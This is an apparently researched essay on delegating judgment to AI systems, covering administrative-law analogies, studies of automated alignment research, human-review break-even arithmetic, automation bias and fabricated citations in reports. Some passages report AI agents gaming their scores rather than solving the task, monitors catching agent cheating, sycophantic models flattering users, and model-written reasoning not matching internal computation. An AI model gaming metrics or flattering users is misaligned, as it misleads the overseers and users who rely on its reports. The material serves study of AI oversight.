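Governments already delegate to experts whose work they can't fully check. The US Congress creates agencies that know more about their fields than legislators or judges do, and those agencies may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, which governs these agencies, for rules about using AI to help regulate AI.

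One lesson is to limit what the expert may decide. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people might likewise make, or closely supervise, decisions about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and whether armies may use autonomous AI.

A good procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge who can't tell whether an agency's limit on a chemical is correct can still check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than ones it made up afterward. Agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules. The people affected may know something the experts missed, and taking part gives them more reason to accept the result.

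Caputo applies this to an AI company that must decide when a new model is dangerous enough to need comprehensive testing. Under clear guidance, an AI system could do the technical research and propose a threshold, giving its reasons, and an accountable person could accept or reject the proposal. He would also let AI decide how to divide work among the people who look for a model's weaknesses, as long as a person approves any major change.

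The comparison is weakest on whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Judges can look for signs of a made-up justification in an agency's documents and its officials' testimony. A language model can write down its reasoning, but Tomašev and colleagues note that this text doesn't always match what happens inside the model. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's internal workings will eventually provide a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. Until they do, an AI system's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. Speed is another difference, since a court may spend months on one rule, while an AI system could make thousands of decisions in a day. Reviewers would therefore have to examine samples or the general policy.

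### The cost of waiting

Waiting can do harm. If a diagnostic program is better than doctors, patients may die while a hospital confirms it. Barnett's argument about the 60 million people who die each year is the same objection on a larger scale.

A simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Let B be the benefit that a hospital gives up by waiting a year, f the chance that the program has a serious fault, H the harm the fault would do, and d the chance that a year of testing would find the fault in time. The hospital should wait if

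d × f × H > B.

Suppose a hospital would lose $2 million in benefits by delaying an AI system to test it. The system has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause $100 million of harm, and testing has a 60% chance of finding that fault. Waiting then prevents $3 million of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. If testing had only a 20% chance of finding the fault, waiting would prevent $1 million of harm on average, and the hospital should go ahead. It should also go ahead if it could reverse the damage quickly enough to limit the harm to $10 million. Delay makes sense mainly when mistakes are grave and hard to undo, and only if somebody uses the time to improve the checks.

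The hospital also has options between waiting and full reliance. It could run the program alongside its doctors and look into the cases where they disagree. Some patients would benefit immediately, and the hospital would learn where the program fails.

Competition makes waiting harder, because a company that skips expensive checks can charge less than one that does them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want "safety floors", compulsory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. They also worry that without a guaranteed minimum, only richer users could afford reliable service.

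In alignment research, waiting could be the more dangerous choice. Carlsmith warns that if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor, safety researchers may run out of time. Slowing capabilities research would help, but he doubts the world can manage a long global pause. If it can't, people may have to hand safety research over to AI on weaker evidence than they would like.

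Another objection is that the view holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Hospitals employ surgeons without any proof that they will never make a serious mistake. But surgeons tend to have different weaknesses from one another. If 1,000 hospitals use the same program, one weakness affects the patients of all of them, which is a good reason to test the program more thoroughly than any single surgeon, though not to demand perfection. A hospital that always wants one more test will never delegate, however good the program becomes. To avoid this, it can write down before testing begins which results would be good enough for it to stop checking every case.

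## Whether AI systems can make evaluative judgments

Deciding in advance which test results would be good enough is an evaluative judgment, and philosophers have long doubted that a machine can make one. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes judgment from "reckoning", his term for calculation with representations such as words, numbers and images. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world those representations describe, a world in which things matter. A nurse who reads a normal temperature on a chart but sees the patient shivering will doubt the chart, because she cares about the patient. A system that only reckons has no stake in whether the chart is right. Smith argues that no method known or proposed in 2019 would produce a machine capable of judgment, though he doesn't rule out that one could exist.

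Two older arguments are about human skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts mostly don't follow rules, but see what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a way of life in common with other people. Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Programs now learn to recognize faces from examples, without being told how. This answers part of both arguments, but it may not where the examples leave out what the expert knows.

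Each argument implies a failure that people could observe. If Smith is right, a system should keep improving its score after the score has stopped reflecting what people wanted. If Dreyfus is right, it might list every consideration and still not tell which ones matter. If Polanyi is right, its work might meet every written requirement but miss standards that practitioners never wrote down. A defender of Smith could say that a system might avoid all these failures and still not judge, because nothing matters to it. That may be so, but then Smith's argument gives a hospital no reason to expect worse decisions, only a reason to keep some decisions human even if machines would decide better.

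### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of one small kind of judgment, deciding what to try next when the answer isn't obvious. Anthropic used records of its researchers working with its model Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64%. With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

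The comparison favors the models, because Anthropic picked moments at which it knew the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that both rates apply to the same model and that a share b of a researcher's decisions are detours. The model then has the better idea in

0.64 × b + 0.20 × (1 − b)

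of all decisions. That exceeds one half only if b is above 0.68, and it is hard to believe that two thirds of a competent researcher's decisions are detours. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, but at the time the researcher doesn't know which decisions are the bad ones.

The result at strong moments also shows that the judging model didn't simply prefer whatever another Claude proposed. But the comparison has another weakness. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared something that had happened with an untested idea that sounded promising.

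### Research with a fixed score

Agents do much better when people have already decided how to measure success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

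PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. The agents had the advantage of working for 800 hours in total and submitting as many attempts for scoring as they liked. People also chose the problem and how to score it, and started each agent in a different direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

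The agents' methods didn't always work on other data or models. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on a larger Claude model, using Anthropic's production system, the gain was only half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly.

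Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One used the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics question is often right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Smith's argument predicts this failure. But students who memorize old exam papers do much the same, and people don't conclude from this that the students can't make judgments.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made that kind of cheating harder. Their agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The score for each behavior was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap to perfection on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric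 mean of zero. The researchers also kept one further test hidden, and for all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model on that test too. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would look about 13 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge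 both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a researcher's idea to start from, the agents' results didn't improve. Assigned directions did help in the weak-to-strong project, but they spread nine agents across different approaches, while Chen and colleagues limited the whole team to one idea. People may be useful for keeping a search broad even when their own ideas are no better than the agents'.

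### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no score to guide them. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

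The agents did all the engineering, and the authors found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents couldn't tell when they had enough evidence. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after tests on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented the failures as findings. A copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections the authors later made, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

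This is close to the failure Dreyfus's argument predicts, since the agents had the decisive criticisms but treated them like the trivial ones. The study fits Smith's argument less well. The agents dropped attractive claims when their data didn't support them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on a different answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had made no progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tried on one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

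Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, ordinary disagreement between reviewers probably doesn't explain grades of 1 and 2 from people who know the question that well.

### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Newer models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six of them in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing. First alone and then as a team of copies, it proposed five cheap experiments per paper, estimated the chance that each would reach a stated result, and ranked them. Other AI systems ran the 415 experiments and judged their value.

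The models were better at predicting outcomes than at choosing experiments. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), was 0.192. Lower is better, and always giving the usual success rate would have scored 0.240. The experiment a model ranked highest was the judges' favorite in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first was the favorite about as often, so the ranking added little or nothing. Kanke didn't ask human researchers to rank the experiments, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better.

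Some systems predict research results better than experts do. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training and a tool for finding papers. Given two ideas about language processing, the system picked the one that performed better on benchmarks 64.4% of the time, much more often than 25 human experts did. It did nearly as well on unpublished ideas, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorized results.

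Models are much less reliable at recognizing which ideas experienced researchers prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. It estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and flipping a coin would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, along with reviewers' soundness scores. Models that judged these proposals were strongly biased toward approval, according to Kanke's summary.

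An AI system that disagrees with experts may still be judging well, because experts can misjudge ideas too. In an earlier experiment that Kanke cites, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models with what researchers do rather than what they say they prefer. They gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers only 18% as much as the papers matched one another. They matched far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete methods and plans.

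This is roughly what someone who agrees with Polanyi would expect. A model can find open problems in a field's papers, but researchers may never write down much of their sense of which method will work. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that people writing in August 2026 had seen work from earlier that year and the models hadn't. Because a model could disagree with a field and still be right, Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated proposals with no human counterpart lowest. They may share the habits of their field, but the result is some evidence that the models weren't finding opportunities everyone else had missed.

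### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting world events is a cleaner test because anyone can eventually check the forecasts against what happened. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. In September, an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports a July analysis in which AI matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on a standard set of questions. However, a tournament isn't a controlled comparison with the best human forecasters, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company,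 describes such wins as more like "exhibition results".

That author still thinks AI has worse judgment than people, because it lacks the tacit knowledge that comes from living, but he now considers this less important than he used to. Forecasters often rely on judgment because they don't have time for a full analysis. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. A machine can apparently match an expert without having the expert's tacit knowledge, as Meehl's equations did with far less information.

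Someone making a decision usually needs a conditional forecast instead, such as what will happen to crime if the city cuts its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these forecasts about a year ago. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute believe AI still trails the best people on them. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check because, as in the bail study, nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision.

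### Moral advice

Moral advice can't be checked against later events, so researchers have asked people to rate it. Aharoni and colleagues, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which was which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

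People can rate an AI system's answers highly because the answers flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated the flattering answers as better. A model that told a man he was right to stop speaking to his sister might therefore get a higher rating than a friend who told him to call her.

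Researchers can test for flattery about facts because the test can include the right answer. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced this kind of flattery by training a model not to abandon a true statement when the user disagreed. To reduce flattery in personal advice, such as advice about a sister, someone would first have to define good advice.

### Judging by a standard and choosing one

Machines have had their strongest results on tasks where later events or a scoring program show how good the answer was. In those tasks, as in the bail study, people had chosen what counted as success. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) similarly distinguishes forecasting outcomes from choosing a direction for a project.

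A model that scored 77% on Baig and colleagues' test would have learned to predict what safety researchers prefer, but it would not have chosen the standard, because the researchers set it. The low scores show that models are poor at applying a standard people haven't fully put into words, but they are not evidence about whether a machine could set a good one.

Part of the work of choosing a standard can be tested. Chen and colleagues found that gains from training against a single test didn't carry over to other tests, so some sets of tests are measurably better than others. An experimenter could describe a bad behavior in words, let an agent pick the tests, and then see whether the resulting gains held up on tests the agent had never seen. Wen and colleagues consider designing evaluations the main bottleneck in alignment research, so an agent that did it well would take over much of the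 work people still do. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, and these experiments don't rule that out.

Such an experiment would still not settle a choice like New York's between less crime and fewer people in jail. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered a model's score on a test of general ability, no matter how much more honest it made the model. A hospital might accept a slightly less capable model that deceived its staff less often, while a company that sells coding tools might not.

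## Whether a human reviewer improves an AI system's decisions

Once a hospital has chosen its standard, it can let a program make the decisions and have a doctor check each one. The doctor can use extra knowledge to correct the program's mistakes, but she can also overrule decisions that were right, so her review may make the results worse.

### The break-even condition

Let a be the probability that the AI system is right. The reviewer corrects a share h of its wrong outputs and spoils a share f of its right ones. After her review, the share of right decisions is

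a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

This is higher than a, the system's accuracy without her, only if

(1 − a)h > af.

The left side is the share of decisions she corrects, and the right side is the share she spoils. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions if she corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of right ones.

| Accuracy of the AI system | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
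|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 240 | +5.6 points |
| 95% | 200 | 285 | −0.85 points |
| 99% | 40 | 297 | −2.57 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as in chess, a better system leaves her fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. Her corrections and mistakes cancel out when a equals h / (h + f), which is about 93% here. To improve a system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to spoil less than about 0.4% of its right outputs. The reviewer in Huq's housing example made the program's results worse for the same reason.

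The reviewer can lower f, the share of the system's correct decisions that she wrongly overrides, by overriding only when she is very sure. If that cuts h, the share of the system's errors that she corrects, to 0.2 and f to 0.005, her review raises the accuracy of the 95% accurate system by about 0.5 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.85. Meehl's exception for the man with the broken leg is an example of such an override.

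### When a few errors cost far more than the rest

Accuracy counts every error equally. If some errors are worse than others, review is worthwhile when

(1 − a) × h × (average cost of the errors corrected) > a × f × (average cost of the errors added),

leaving aside the reviewer's pay.

The 95% accurate system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. Suppose ten of them are severe and each does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. If the reviewer corrects 40% of both kinds, she removes 4 severe errors and 196 ordinary ones, which together do as much harm as 596 ordinary errors. If the 285 errors she adds are all ordinary, her review reduces the total harm even though it lowers accuracy. This would be true even if she corrected only one severe error along with the 196 ordinary ones.

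But she may be worse at recognizing severe errors, particularly if she rarely sees one. If she misses all ten, her review does more harm than good. Her own mistakes can be severe too. If four of her 285 mistakes are severe, the 285 together do as much harm as 681 ordinary errors, which is more than she prevents. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its doctors catch and introduce, as well as how many.

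### Experiments with people, AI and both

Many experiments compare people who have help from AI with people who don't. To find out whether people improve an AI system's decisions, researchers also need the system's score on its own. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted the results to Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and pooled 370 of these values.

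People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the average was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone, by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results for creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

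Whether people or the AI system performed better alone mattered even more. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system did, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI system that was 73% accurate on each task. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the system, which was still below the system's own 73%. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the system.

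The system was 73% accurate on both tasks, so the difference must come from the people. They reached 90% on the bird task, which means they corrected at least 63% of the system's errors. Their accuracy on the hotel task was only 69%, so they replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

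The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI combinations, because the human or AI that scored higher alone may have done so partly by luck, which would exaggerate the combinations' shortfall. Researchers also chose tasks and procedures that may not resemble those in ordinary workplaces.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered only generative AI and shared almost no studies with the earlier analysis. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone,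 by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20, so its direction is more certain than its size.

The break-even condition implies that the shortfall should grow as AI systems improve, unless reviewers improve too. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is consistent with this, but the confidence intervals overlap. The 2026 analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, so probably few of them used the newest models.

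### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin diseases. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that looks up medical guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

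The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. However, the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored about 5 points higher by accepting everything it proposed. Of the 92 times CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer 31 times, so h is about 0.34. Of the 644 times it was right, they ended with a wrong answer 67 times, so f is about 0.10. Reviewers with those rates improve a system's decisions only if it is right less than about 76% of the time.

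In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to CORA's right one, so most of the damage came from doctors trusting CORA too little.

The test also removed an advantage doctors have in practice. The doctors and CORA worked from the same written question, but a doctor at a bedside can also see how ill the patient looks and ask her more questions. This gives the doctor information that CORA lacks, which could raise h considerably.

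In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. With a customized version of GPT-4, they scored 85% if they saw its analysis first and 82% if they worked on the case first. The paper reports a score for the AI system alone of 90% in its summary and 87% in its results, based on 30 of the system's answers. It reports no significant difference between the system alone and the doctors who used it, so the trial doesn't clearly show that the doctors made the system's work better or worse.

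In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 doctors, 76 of whom finished, to diagnose rare diseases with either the internet alone or the internet and a specialized model. The model raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. That is a strong argument for giving it to doctors, but it doesn't show whether the doctors improved on the model's own diagnoses. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that doctors with AI did not always do better than the AI alone in studies that tested both, though they call the evidence preliminary.

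### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their GPS into rivers and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car hit an object on the road.

Automation bias lowers both h and f in the break-even condition. A reviewer who accepts every AI decision neither corrects errors nor introduces them, so the hospital pays for a check that has no effect on its decisions. The check can still do harm if the hospital has dropped other safeguards because it believes a doctor is checking.

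*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that measured how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. The 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

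In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the chatbot were more confident on average than those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

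Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an outside system's answer instead of working one out. It was worse under time pressure. When people had 30 seconds per puzzle and the chatbot gave a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only about 6% of the time.

These experiments probably overstate how often a professional reviewer would defer to an AI system. Nobody asked the participants to check the chatbot's work, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who didn't know the answer. Participants also had little reason to expect a popular chatbot to be wrong half the time. As Shaw and Nave point out, deferring to a system that is usually more accurate can be sensible.

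People can also lose trust too easily. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Yet one mistake is little reason to think worse of a system already known to be wrong a tenth of the time. Suppose a reviewer of such a system corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its right answers, which raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. After an embarrassing failure, she becomes suspicious and corrects 50% of the errors but spoils 10% of the right answers. Her review now lowers accuracy by 4 points.

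A reviewer has to reject an AI system's wrong outputs and accept its right ones, but the signs she uses to tell them apart can mislead her. Doctors in the CORA study relied on the system's citations. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, she adopted its answer 77% of the time if she thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if she didn't. When she was right and CORA was wrong, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and doctors may have judged the citations more generously once CORA had persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which citations raised people's trust in an AI system's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random.

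### Ways to make review more useful

One remedy is to have people review only the cases in which the system is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 95% accurate system can separate its 10,000 decisions into 8,000 on which it is 99% accurate and 2,000 on which it is 79% accurate. The reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers would add a net 85 errors if she reviewed everything. If she reviews only the 2,000 doubtful decisions, she corrects 168 errors and spoils about 47 right answers, which raises accuracy to 96.2% with a fifth of the work. A severe error among the other 8,000 could still go unnoticed because nobody reviews them.

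Selective referral also requires reviewers who do well on the cases they receive. In the CORA study, doctors found no supporting citation for 168 of CORA's answers. By the study's counts, CORA was right on 73% of these and 92% of the rest, so a missing citation was a useful warning sign. But the doctors got 58% of the 168 right on their own and 65% after seeing CORA's answer. Sending them these cases would have lowered accuracy, because the questions that were hard for CORA were also hard for them.

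At least one of the doctor and CORA was right in 94% of cases, so a method that could always tell which one to believe would have done much better than either alone. The doctors couldn't reliably tell by reading the citations.

The experimental evidence for dividing work between people and AI is encouraging but limited. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. Their average g was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labor did better relative to the stronger party than those without it, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. These results support selective referral only indirectly, because selective referral divides up cases rather than the parts of a task.

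Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI system's, so that it can't influence them. Everett's team tested this by randomly assigning doctors to work on the case before or after seeing the system's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, which may be due to chance. They also scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a difference that is probably real. The system's second opinion may not have been independent, because doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case. The transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its analysis despite instructions to the contrary. A better design would withhold the doctor's answer from the system until it had finished its analysis.

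All the doctors in the CORA study answered first, and most of the harm came when they kept a wrong answer. Committing to an answer may protect people from automation bias but make them slower to accept a correction. Neither study establishes that judging first improves the final decision.

Explanations of the AI system's answers made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more over working alone when the system explained its answers. That isn't enough to show that explanations make people better reviewers, because a persuasive explanation can also lead them to accept a wrong answer.

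Payment combined with feedback produced the clearest improvement in the Wharton experiments. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 8% compared with 12%. If every rejected wrong answer became right and every rejected right answer became wrong, the control group could improve only a system that was right less than 62% of the time. Payment and feedback would raise that limit to 84%.

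That is a large improvement, but many AI systems are already more accurate than 84% on routine decisions. Immediate feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. A hospital could provide it by adding old cases with confirmed diagnoses to a doctor's queue, but this is harder when the work under review is a long report or a large program.

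## How people find subtle errors in work done by AI

Someone who reviews a long report or program usually has no correct version to compare it with. Some errors are still easy to find, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it. A subtle error is one that a person who knows the subject can miss even after reading the whole document carefully. Rereading rarely helps, because the evidence of the error is outside the document. It may be in a library catalog, in the result of a test that nobody has run, or in what the client actually wanted to know. The error may also be an omission, such as a paragraph that the document should contain.

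### Invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte finished its report the following July. Letters that DEWR later released show that a journalist passed on a welfare scholar's concerns about the report in August. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither exists. The titles were plausible because she had written a real book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

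Another footnote gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The journalist's message said Deloitte had used the article to justify a design principle, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. A catalog search would have exposed the invented books, but somebody had to read Carney's article to find out that it didn't support the report.

Deloitte said AI tools had probably contributed to the errors. Its staff had used them to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of about A$97,600. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review, and the firm maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. The department published the corrected report in October, but DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a notice of further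 corrections in February 2026.

Invented sources also get past scientific peer review. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of 2.5 million biomedical articles. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, the team's software checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, about one in 24,000, in 2,810 articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

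The audit can't show that AI caused the increase. Practical Neurology adds that the researchers estimated how many flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications the software missed, so the true number may be higher. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

### Code that passes its tests

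Programmers check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests can only catch mistakes their writers thought of. To see how much tests miss, METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. Nearly all of these had passed an automated test suite. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

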